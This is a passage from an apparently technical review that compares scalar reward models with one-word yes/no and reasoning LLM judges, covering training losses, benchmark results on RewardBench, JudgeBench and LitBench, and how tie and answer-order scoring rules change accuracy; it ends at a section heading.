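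Liu, Zhang and Xiao suggest that 16 separately computed probabilities have no common scale, though training can apparently supply one. An 8B model that also scores each candidate by "yes" against "no", but was trained to do so on search data, reached 78.4%, the best result in the comparison. These tests used images and search queries, so the size of the gap may not carry over to grading text.

### Training on the words "yes" and "no"

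The simplest way to train a judge is to show it labelled answers and raise the probability of the right word. For a good answer, the loss is −log p(Yes), which splits into two parts:

−log p(Yes) = −log(verdict probability) − log(p(Yes) + p(No))

In the example, the loss of 0.22 consists of 0.17 from the verdict probability and 0.05 from the probability on other tokens. The first part equals −log sigmoid(log-odds score), the loss for an outcome reward model. The second part disappears as the judge learns to answer "yes" or "no".

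If the two forms are so close, training them on the same labels should give similar results. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) made roughly this comparison in *Generative Verifiers*, an early Google DeepMind study of trained yes/no judges. They trained Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to judge solutions to word puzzles and grade-school mathematics. For the mathematics, they generated 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 problems and kept up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem. One judge learned to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" with a single word. The baseline used the logit of one special token as its score, so it was also a linear scorer.

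In best-of-N selection, the one-word judge did about as well as the baseline or slightly better. The slight advantage may not come from the one-word answers, because the judge was also trained to write correct solutions, which improved its verdicts.

A developer can also train a small judge on a large judge's verdicts. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7B judge on 160,000 verdicts from a 72B model, with 1 and 0 in place of "yes" and "no". The judge compares an answer with a reference answer written by an expert. Its token probability is the reward in reinforcement learning, so an answer can receive a reward of 0.84 instead of 1. The paper reports that these soft rewards worked better than binary rewards from fixed matching rules. That comparison changes both the grader and the form of the reward, so it does not isolate the benefit of using a probability.

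Sampling more votes made little difference in their setting. The 72B model's majority verdict agreed with GPT-4o's at a kappa above 0.86 for every number of votes they tried, so they used one. The judge's verdicts probably varied little between samples because the prompt included a reference answer.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The larger gains in *Generative Verifiers* came from a reasoning judge, which wrote out a step-by-step check before its verdict. One solution it graded divides 90 minutes of editing by 7.5 hours of total work and gets 12% as the share of time spent editing. The scalar baseline gave this solution a 0.84 probability of being correct. The reasoning judge's check identified the mismatched units, and the judge gave the solution a probability of 0.25.

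The reasoning judge's score was the average probability of "Yes" over 32 analyses. Averaging helps because the probability after one analysis mostly reflects that analysis. If the judge has just written that a function fails on lists of even length, it will almost certainly answer "No", even if the analysis is wrong. Four analyses of the same function might give probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.99. Each one is close to 0 or 1, and only their average, 0.75, reflects the disagreement. A judge that answers without writing an analysis first doesn't have this variation, so its probability only needs to be computed once.

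With 16 solutions per grade-school problem to choose from, the 9B reasoning judge raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. That gain is over using no judge. The margins over the scalar baseline were smaller on a set of multiple-choice mathematics tests:

| Subject | No judge | Scalar baseline | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
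| College | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The reasoning judge was also trained on more information than the baseline, which was given only the labels. For mathematics, the judge's training data included analyses that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote with access to a correct solution. The trained judge also beat a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro at the same task, but that is a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence about how well prompting a current model would work.

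Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues needed the correct solutions because filtering analyses by verdict alone keeps many with poor reasoning. A judge that guesses still reaches the right verdict half the time.

Reinforcement learning can train the judge without example analyses to copy. The judge writes several analyses of the same answer, and each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Suppose the criterion is whether the median function handles lists of even length, and three of eight analyses correctly end in "no". The average reward is 0.375. A common version of the method weights each analysis by the difference between its reward and this average, so training makes the three correct analyses more probable, with a weight of 0.625, and the other five less probable, with a weight of 0.375. An analysis that reaches the right verdict by luck still earns full reward,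 so the weakness that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues describe remains.

Reasoning helps only when the answer takes several steps to check. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option without writing anything. They sorted 738 questions by whether Qwen3.8-27B could answer them without writing. Jev was right on 97.5% of the questions Qwen could answer this way and 74% of the 92 it could not. Jev's accuracy fell from 99% on questions for which Qwen needed fewer than 250 tokens of reasoning to 50% on those that took more than 4,000. In a separate test on activity logs, telling Jev to think step by step barely changed its accuracy (81% against 80%), because it had nowhere to write the steps.

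An earlier version of Jev showed a similar split when it judged pairs of answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that it was competitive on ordinary preferences but 9 to 20 points behind the best judges when correctness had to be verified. One pass may be enough to tell whether a function sorts its input, because the sorting is visible in the code, but checking that the function returns the right value for every list may require tracing cases.

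Even when a judge reasons, scoring answers separately can work less well than comparing them. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) used 64 solutions to each of 256 competition problems, all from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Choosing the most common answer solved 68.4% of the problems. Choosing with a 72B scalar reward model solved 66.8%, and using QwQ itself as a yes/no reasoning judge solved 69.1%. When QwQ compared up to 16 solutions at a time and picked the best, it solved 72.1%. The yes/no judge solved about six more problems than the reward model, and Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the reward model's result to training data unlike the solutions it had to score.

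### One token or thousands

A scalar reward model and a one-word judge of the same size use about the same amount of compute, because each processes the text once. A judge that writes out its reasoning uses far more. Grading 16 answers on 10 criteria takes 160 verdicts, or 160 output tokens if each verdict is one word. If the judge writes a 2,000-token analysis for each verdict, the total is 320,000 tokens. Averaging 32 analyses per verdict raises it to about 10 million.

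In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between accuracy, latency and cost on 92,000 questions from 105 tasks. The largest one-pass models matched or beat fast commercial language models on accuracy at a quarter of the latency. A reasoning model was the most accurate, but it cost about 70 times as much as a fast language model. Reinforcement learning may need millions of grades, so a developer may be unable to afford a reasoning judge.

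## Which agrees better with human judgement when both learn from the same data?

A reward head and a one-word judge compute almost the same kind of score, so if they learn from the same labels, they should agree with people about equally often. The few experiments that keep the data roughly fixed mostly support this. The gaps are larger when a judge's labels name a criterion or when the judge reasons before its verdict, but most of the experiments showing these larger gaps change several things at once.

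The most detailed comparison is *RLBFF* ("reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback"), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025). They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model, a one-word yes/no judge and a reasoning judge on labels for largely the same prompts and answers.

### Turning written feedback into yes/no labels

The labels came from HelpSteer3, a public collection of 40,821 prompts with two answers each. Up to three people wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on every answer, and annotators recorded which answer they preferred. The Bradley-Terry model learned from the preferences.

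NVIDIA used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to convert the written feedback into labels for the two judges. For each piece of feedback, DeepSeek-V3 listed the principles mentioned, quoted the passage supporting each one, and recorded whether the answer satisfied it (yes, no or partially). For example, feedback that a corrected program would be better with comments in the code became the label "includes inline comments: no".

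NVIDIA then discarded most of these labels. It dropped the 2.2% whose quoted passage did not match the feedback and the 13.8% marked "partially", since annotators may mean different things by it. It also dropped "helpfulness", which is an overall verdict. The strictest filter kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had raised a similar one about the same answer. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 counting the three annotators' versions of a principle as one. These included 1,414 different principles, most commonly clarity, accuracy and relevance.

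The labels are therefore human opinions as interpreted by a language model. Three volunteers checked 126 of them against the original feedback, and a majority supported the label in 88.9% of cases, although the volunteers agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.447).

### Three graders, three benchmarks

The Bradley-Terry model and the one-word judge both started from Llama 3.3 70B and were trained for one pass over their data. The one-word judge takes a prompt, an answer and a principle, and its score is the log-odds of "yes". The reasoning judge started from Qwen3-32B and was trained with reinforcement learning to write an analysis before its verdict. All three score each answer separately, and the table shows how often the better answer got the higher score.

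| Grader | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| One-word yes/no judge | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| Reasoning judge | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |

The reasoning judge leads on the first two benchmarks, but these mostly test whether an answer is correct. It comes last on PrincipleBench, where the labels are human verdicts on a range of qualities. It also needs more than 10 seconds per task, compared with less than 0.1 for the other two, and its training took 512 node-hours (hours on an eight-GPU machine), compared with 24 for the one-word judge and 30 for the Bradley-Terry model.

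### Style against substance

RM-Bench measures how much style affects a grader's choice between correct and incorrect answers. The answers come in several styles, from short plain text to long text with headings and lists. In easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A grader unaffected by style would score about the same on all three kinds of pair.

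| Grader | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 89.2% | 82.0% | 64.2% |
| One-word yes/no judge | 85.5% | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| Reasoning judge | 88.9% | 86.4% | 83.4% |

The Bradley-Terry model loses 25 points between easy and hard pairs, and the one-word judge loses 5. This pattern would make sense if the people who labelled the training pairs tended to pick longer, better formatted answers, because that preference would help the reward model on easy pairs and hurt it on hard ones. An older NVIDIA reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, fell from 92.5% on easy pairs to 43.1% on hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing.

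The overall RM-Bench score is the average of the scores on easy, normal and hard pairs. The one-word judge leads the Bradley-Terry model by 5 points overall, mainly because it is 16 points ahead on hard pairs. It is 3 points ahead on normal pairs and 4 points behind on easy ones. The gap also varies by subject. The judge scores 85.3% on chat against the Bradley-Terry model's 73.6%, but the Bradley-Terry model is slightly ahead in mathematics (82.7% against 81.9%).

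Reasoning alone does not stop a judge from being swayed by style. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RIGHTDIFF* that a judge rewarded in training only for the correct final verdict learns to rely on length and formatting, then writes plausible criteria to justify its choice.

### How much of the lead comes from the format?

The one-word judge differs from the Bradley-Terry model in its output, its labels and the information in its prompt. NVIDIA helped separate the effects of these differences with ablations, experiments that change one thing at a time. In one, NVIDIA trained the judge on a single principle, "helpfulness", using answers that all three annotators had rated as clearly helpful or clearly not. In another, it trained the judge on all the principles but always tested it with the principle "accuracy of information".

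| Principles in training | Principle in testing | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | None | 78.5% | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| Helpfulness only | Helpfulness | 79.9% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| All | Accuracy of information | 81.9% | 79.6% | 70.9% |
| All | One for each category | 83.6% | 80.5% | 76.3% |

The second row comes closest to changing only the format, because its judge answers only a general question about helpfulness. That judge scores 1.4 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model on RM-Bench and 2.5 points higher on JudgeBench. Even this small gain may come from the judge's labels, which are unanimous ratings of single answers instead of comparisons.

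Training on many principles raises the RM-Bench score by another 2 points and lowers the JudgeBench score by half a point. The effect is clearest on the hard pairs, where accuracy rises from 72.2% to 79.6%. Labels that separate accuracy from clarity and completeness probably help the model learn that a well-formatted answer can still be wrong.

Choosing a suitable principle for each category brings the largest gain on JudgeBench, 5.4 of the 7.4 points. The Bradley-Terry model cannot use this information. A developer who knows what matters in a task can benefit from this gain, but it comes from the question the judge is asked, so it is little evidence of which kind of grader learns better from the same data.

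The choice of principles is also somewhat suspect. NVIDIA says it used the principle that best describes each category, yet it used "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions. If it tried several principles and kept the one with the highest score, the result is too optimistic. NVIDIA did choose its consensus filter by comparing three versions on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. A looser filter, which kept 95,000 labels, lowered the JudgeBench score from 76.3% to 72.3%, and a stricter one, which kept 11,000, lowered it to 73.7%. With either filter, the lead over the Bradley-Terry model would have been 3 to 5 points instead of 7.

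### The result on human labels

NVIDIA built PrincipleBench from annotations that the HelpSteer3 team had collected but not released. Three people had checked each answer for seven kinds of fault, such as incorrect information, repetition and missed requirements. NVIDIA kept only the pairs in which all three agreed that one answer had a given fault and the other did not. This left 487 fairly clear-cut pairs.

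On this benchmark, the one-word judge scored 91.6% and the Bradley-Terry model 89.5%, a difference of about ten pairs that could easily be chance. The Bradley-Terry model does this well even though its input doesn't identify the fault at issue, presumably because people usually prefer the answer without the fault. Both graders learned from the annotation project that also supplied the test labels.

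The reasoning judge's deficit of 6 to 8 points is harder to dismiss. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason about mathematics and code concentrate on correctness and neglect qualities such as clarity. Their own results don't fit this explanation well, because the reasoning judge scored lower than the Bradley-Terry model on pairs that differ in factual accuracy (84.0% against 91.5%), and its weakest subject was science and mathematics (70.8%). The deficit may instead come from the different base model. The judge may also assign nearly all the probability to one verdict once it has written an analysis, so that when both answers get a "yes", the small difference between their scores is mostly noise.

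JudgeBench and PrincipleBench count a pair as correct only if the grader picks the right answer in both orders. This lowers the scores of graders that compare two answers and are swayed by their order, a bias that a grader scoring answers one at a time cannot have. NVIDIA tested the effect on RewardAnything, which reads the candidate answers together. On JudgeBench it was right in 77.1% of pairs when the better answer came first, 65.1% when it came second, and 62.6% in both orders. Averaging the two orders gives 71.1%, which would put it above NVIDIA's Bradley-Terry model at 68.9%, but the stricter rule puts it 6 points below that model.

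### Creative writing

Stories have no correct answer, so agreement here depends much more on taste. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) paired stories from a Reddit forum whose members write in response to shared prompts, and used upvotes to decide which story in each pair was better. They kept a pair only if the winner had a clear lead in votes and had appeared later than the loser, since an older story has had more time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won about half the time. This left 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs.

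They then trained Bradley-Terry models and judges on the same pairs. The judges read both stories and replied "A" or "B", so this is not quite a test of yes/no judges. The best Bradley-Terry model and the best trained judge each matched readers' votes on 78% of the test pairs. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched 73%. Training on the votes therefore added about 5 points, and the choice between a reward head and a one-word verdict made almost no difference.

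Even that 5-point lead depends on the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured the same Claude model at 76.3% on LitBench and GPT-5 at 76.2%. The trained models are less than 2 points ahead of these judges, which are no longer current.

How the training pairs were selected mattered more than the kind of grader. A small Bradley-Terry model levelled off at 65% without the rule about posting times and at 70% without length balancing, although both datasets contained many times more pairs. Without length balancing, the model preferred the longer story most of the time.

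Agreement with Reddit votes was also a poor guide to how readers would judge machine-written stories. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then used their Bradley-Terry model to pick the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers preferred the story picked as best only 56.4% of the time.

Graders with no training on similar labels did even worse in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, after removing texts with factual or grammatical errors. Scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and prompted judges 53.9%, both close to guessing. The paper's headline figure of 81.8% for reward models that reason first is the English score of one model, and the other two it tested scored between 50% and 63%. Wang, Wang and colleagues later measured what appears to be the same model at 52.6% on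 the same benchmark, so the headline figure should carry little weight.

### Does reasoning help when the data are the same?

In LitBench, a judge that wrote an analysis before choosing a story scored 72%, while one that chose directly scored 78%. In NVIDIA's study, reasoning improved results on correctness but seemed to worsen them on human labels. Two experiments from 2026 that keep the base model fixed give clearer evidence.

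In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to judge pairs of answers in two ways, either by naming the better answer in its first token or by reasoning first. They used the same 20,000 training examples for both, but trained the first with labelled answers and the second with reinforcement learning.

| Qwen3 8B grader | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
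| Verdict in the first token | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% |
| Verdict after reasoning | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| Scalar reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% |

Reasoning added 4 to 8 points. But the scalar reward model in the last row, which other developers built on the same base model, scores higher on two of the three benchmarks without any reasoning. It was trained on about 20 million annotated examples, roughly a thousand times as many. More labels can apparently replace much of what reasoning adds, at least on tests like these. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that its own Bradley-Terry model, trained on a small selected dataset, scored below an earlier Skywork model on RewardBench despite a stronger base model, and it also attributes the difference to the amount of data.

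The second experiment suggests why reasoning failed in LitBench, where Fein and colleagues had trained their judge to imitate analyses written by GPT-4.1. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used the same stories. They trained a 32B judge to choose directly, which matched the votes 79% of the time, and then used its choices as labels for smaller models. A 4B reasoning judge agreed with these labels 60.0% of the time before training, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's analyses, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. At every size from 0.6B to 14B, judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning agreed with the labels more often than judges that chose directly.

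So the loss in LitBench probably came from the training method, not from reasoning itself. However, the labels in this experiment came from a larger judge model, so it shows that reasoning can help a judge match that model, but not that it can help a judge match human readers. The reasoning judges agreed more with the labels, but when Raychev and colleagues used the small judges to train story-writing models, the direct judges led to better stories in seven of eight matched settings, according to the 32B judge. That judge also chooses directly, so it may share some of the direct judges' preferences.

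Reasoning judges also sometimes learn from human information that a reward head never receives. This may account for part of the ranking lead that *RRC* reports for models that generate text. Both kinds of grader started from the same 3B base model and learned from the same preference data, but only the model that generates text could learn from the written reasons people gave for their choices. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such reasons by training two 7B reasoning judges on the same pairs. One earned a reward only for the correct verdict. The other earned an extra reward when its analysis resembled a human critique, and it scored 73.8% on HelpSteer3's preferences, against the first judge's 71.3%, and higher on all six other benchmarks. The two judges have the same output format, so the gain comes from the extra supervision. NVIDIA's yes/no labels also came from written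 feedback, and the Bradley-Terry model in that study was not trained on it.

The gap between the two graders on matched data can be small when labels record correctness instead of preference. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports about 91.0% for the scalar baseline and 93.4% for the reasoning judge on the grade-school problems in *Generative Verifiers*.

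### Scientists' ratings

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly the value of training on the right human labels. The researchers had language models propose hypotheses based on recent preprints and asked the preprints' authors to rate them. 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings on scales of 1 to 9. The researchers turned these into pairs by comparing ratings from the same scientist, and tested graders on pairs held out of training.

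| Grader | Feasible | Probably true | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rating singly | 36% | 43% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing | 58% | 60% | 53% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating singly | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 53% | 55% | 49% |
| Trained on scientists' ratings, biology | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Trained on scientists' ratings, social science | 62% | 67% | 64% |

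A score of 30% is more likely to come from ties than from a judge reversing the order. The prompted judges gave most hypotheses nearly the same rating, in the upper middle of the scale, and a prediction counted as correct only if it ranked the pair in the same order as the scientist did. A judge that tied on 40% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 30%. The same judges did 6 to 23 points better when they compared two hypotheses directly, which suggests that rating hypotheses one at a time hid some of the differences they could detect. However, their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without altering its meaning.

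The last three rows are all scalar reward models built on Qwen3, so they show the effect of labels with the output format fixed. Skywork-Reward-V2, which learned from general preferences, scored close to chance on the scientists' pairs. The models trained on scientists' ratings did 9 to 20 points better, though part of that gain may come from their larger base model (14B against 8B) and from separate tests for each field. Bao and colleagues did not train a judge on the same ratings, so the study doesn't show whether a yes/no judge would have learned as much from them.

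They also report that their models exceed human agreement, which they put at 61%. That figure comes from reviewers of conference papers, who had a different task and different texts, so it is only a rough guide to how well scientists would agree about these hypotheses.

The reward models learned to grade only the quality that the scientists had rated. A model trained only on novelty ratings scored 41 to 49% when the researchers tested it on feasibility. To grade a different quality, a yes/no judge would need only a new question, but the prompted judges in this study show that it may answer badly.

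## Why do public benchmarks rank the two kinds differently?

In the results published with RewardBench 2 in 2025, an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model came first, almost five points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On JudgeBench, the reasoning model o3-mini beat the best reward model by 17 points. This reversal is partly due to the labels, since RewardBench 2 covers six kinds of task and JudgeBench tests only correctness. The rules for scoring ties and answer order also matter, because they lower judges' scores and hardly affect those of reward models. Most judges on these benchmarks compare answers or rate them on a scale, so the results apply only indirectly to yes/no judges.

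### Where reward heads lead

Scalar reward models outscored language-model judges from the start on general-purpose benchmarks. RewardBench measures how often a grader prefers the better of two responses, using pairs that people have verified. In Lambert and colleagues' 2024 results for open models, the best reward model scored 89.0% and the best prompted judge, Llama 3 70B, scored 75.4%.

In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues made the task harder by giving the grader four answers, usually with only one correct, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%. They had each judge choose among the four answers in one run and rate each answer from 1 to 10 in another, and reported the better result. The table compares the leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

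| Domain | Source of the labels | Skywork, 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models agree | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | A program checks the constraint | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | Majority answer, checked by hand | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | Rubrics and human checks | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Focus | Wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4% | 80.5% |
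| Ties | Several correct answers, checked by hand | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Average | | 84.1% | 79.5% |

The Ties domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A grader should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green.

Skywork's largest lead is in Focus, and training data probably account for much of it. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same base model on two preference datasets. The one trained on Skywork's data scored 93.7% on Focus, and the one trained on the other dataset scored 71.3%. On factuality, the model trained on Skywork's data scored lower, at 62.9% compared with 74.3%.

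Reward models and judges score almost the same on long answers. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 graders on answers averaging about 3,000 tokens. A 3B Skywork reward model scored 74.9%, GPT-4.1 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 74.4%. However, language models made the labels for every subset except reasoning. GPT-4o scored the answers against criteria it had written, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the winner. The results therefore mostly measure agreement with those two models.

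Huang and colleagues also inserted false or harmful statements at different points in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o missed more of them as the answers got longer, especially in the middle. A Skywork reward model was less affected by length but caught errors near the end more often than earlier ones. The researchers tested only one grader of each kind this way.

### Where reasoning judges lead

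Reasoning judges have their clearest advantage on logic puzzles. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) includes 350 pairs of answers, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same hard question. GPT-4o wrote both answers, so style reveals little about which one is correct.

| Grader | Knowledge | Logic | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 80.9% |
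| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 64.3% |

o3-mini is 23 points ahead of the reward model on logic but less than 4 points ahead on mathematics, where the gap is two pairs out of 56. The overall figures also include 42 coding pairs.

Judging these pairs is about as hard as answering the questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two figures were within a point of each other. A model that can work through a problem before answering should therefore also be better at judging answers to it. Current models score much higher on the benchmark, with Norman and colleagues reporting 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

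In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that tests graders on both human preferences and correctness. The human preferences are 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. Excluding ties, GPT-4o matched 67.7% of the votes and the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6%. On correctness, measured with five test sets that have checkable answers, Athene averaged 69% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68%, but Claude led on mathematics by 86% to 79%.

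Claude's lead on mathematics depended on the prompt. The 86% came from the Arena-Hard prompt, in which the judge writes its own answer before analysing the two candidates. With a plainer prompt from AlpacaEval, its mathematics score fell to 63%, while its agreement with the human votes fell only from 67.3% to 65.3%. Working through the problem evidently helps a judge much more with assessing correctness than with matching human preferences.

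In Long-form RewardBench, where the reasoning labels record whether a solution is correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2% and the best reward head 78.7%. Huang and colleagues present this as a general strength of models that generate text, but Gemini was the only such model above 81%. GPT-4.1 scored 78.4%, just below the best reward head.

### How ties change the result

A reward head almost never gives two answers the same score, while a judge that rates each answer on its own often does. Suppose such a judge gives the two answers different ratings in 50 of 100 pairs, ranks 45 of those 50 correctly, and ties on the other 50.

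| Rule for ties | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as wrong | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| A tie earns half a point | (45 + 25) / 100 | 70% |
| Ties are dropped | 45 / 50 | 90% |

A reward head that ranks 65 of the 100 pairs correctly would score higher than this judge under the first rule and lower under the other two. Half credit for ties gives the judge's average accuracy if a coin flip broke each one, so it suits a developer who must pick one answer. Dropping ties hides how often the judge fails to decide.

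RewardBench 2 splits the credit when a judge's ratings tie, giving half a point for a two-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. Long-form RewardBench counts any tie with a wrong answer as a failure. Under that rule, GPT-4.1 scored 53.1% when it rated each answer and 74.6% when it read all the answers and chose one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 40.8% and 73.6%. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to ties, and they had judges choose among the answers for their main ranking, without using the rating method.

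They also tested small models trained specifically as judges, and many of the replies were unusable. Selene-1-Mini, for example, failed to give a valid rating 71% of the time and scored 25.6%. That score measures how well the model follows an unfamiliar output format more than how well it tells good answers from bad.

Comparing texts keeps some of its advantage over rating them separately even when ties get half credit. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, had two Gemini 3.5 models judge 2,046 short descriptions of how a simulated lunar lander behaved. The judges rated each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions two at a time, or ranked a whole group. The game's own reward determined the correct order.

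| Judge | Rating singly | Comparing two | Ranking a group | Pairs tied when rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

With half credit for ties, comparing or ranking was 7 to 10 points more accurate than rating. Flash's overall rating accuracy of 55.3% implies that it was right only about 61% of the time even on pairs it rated differently. The stronger model was slightly worse at rating because it used the extremes of the scale more, giving 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0.

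The accuracy figures are low partly because the game's reward included a rule about the engines that the prompt did not mention. The test used only one game and no human labels, so the gap may be a different size for chat answers or essays. Plain yes/no verdicts would probably tie at least as often as these ratings did. The test did not include verdict probabilities.

### Why a judge has to be right twice

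To guard against order bias, JudgeBench shows a judge each pair of responses in both orders. The judge earns the point if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory picks or two ties count as wrong.

This rule changes the chance level. A judge that flips a coin for each order picks the correct answer both times with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%. Random scores from a reward head still get 50%, because order cannot affect them. Tan and colleagues use 50% as the random baseline for both kinds of grader, and describe nearly all the trained judges as worse than chance. One of those judges, Prometheus 2 7B, scored 34.9%, which is above the 25% expected from independent guesses.

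For a judge that never calls a tie, average accuracy over the two orders is

share right in both orders + ½ × share right in exactly one order

GPT-4o was right in both orders on 56.6% of pairs. Its average accuracy across the two orders could be anywhere from 56.6%, if its choice never changed with the order, to 78.3%, if its choice changed on all the remaining pairs. The Skywork reward model's 64.3% is within that range, so the published scores are not enough to tell which of the two would be right more often on a single reading. o3-mini would keep its lead, because averaging could only raise its 80.9%. NVIDIA's test of RewardAnything, in the previous section, found a gap of 8.5 points between the average and the stricter both-orders score.

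The stricter rule makes sense for developers who run both orders and discard contradictory verdicts. The average is the better estimate for developers who show each pair once, in random order.

### What improves a prompted judge

Reasoning before the verdict makes small judges more accurate and more consistent. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen3 models on RewardBench, presenting every pair of responses in both orders. Turning on reasoning raised the 4B model's accuracy from 77% to 96% on the mathematics and code pairs and from 60% to 79% on the harder chat pairs. Its verdict stayed the same after swapping the two responses in 91% of cases, up from 83%.

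Averaged over the benchmark, reasoning added 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points and used about eight times as much, because the model processed the examples again for every pair. The exception was safety, where a written rubric brought the 4B model to 95%, compared with 88% for reasoning, probably because the labels follow a policy that the rubric states.

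Larger judges also benefit from more precise instructions and repeated ratings. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had judges rate the answers in RewardBench 2 from 1 to 10, leaving out the Ties domain. They added a one-sentence criterion for each domain, such as whether the mathematical steps are correct, and averaged eight ratings of each answer. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

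| Method | Accuracy | Ties | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 71.7% | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| One rating, with criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 1.1 |
| Average of eight ratings | 81.5% | 4.5% | 5.0 |
| Average of eight, with criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 |

Averaging added 9.8 points and the criterion added 3.0, but ties counted as wrong, so much of the gain from averaging may come from breaking ties. If every tie were between the correct answer and one wrong answer, giving ties half credit would raise the first row to 81.9% and the third to 83.8%, reducing the gain to about 2 points. Breaking ties is still useful, but a developer who compares these scores with the original RewardBench 2 results, which give partial credit for ties, would underestimate the single-rating judge.

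The criterion helped less consistently. It raised GPT-5.4's mathematics score from 61.2% to 73.2% with one rating per answer, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 89.0% to 75.3% with eight. Lail and Markham fixed the criterion's wording before collecting any data, so they did not tune it to the results. However, the criterion specifies what each test question is about, and a developer grading ordinary traffic would first have to work that out.

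The best result in the study came from a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which reached 85.8% with both techniques. That score isn't directly comparable with the Skywork reward model's 84.1%, because Lail and Markham give every prompt equal weight, while the original benchmark averages over domains. If every prompt has equal weight and the Ties domain is left out, Skywork's published scores come to about 89%. If the five domains have equal weight instead, Skywork would get 84.7% and Haiku 84.0%. Skywork, an 8B model, needs four passes per prompt, while Haiku needs 32 written ratings.

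### Do benchmark scores predict usefulness?

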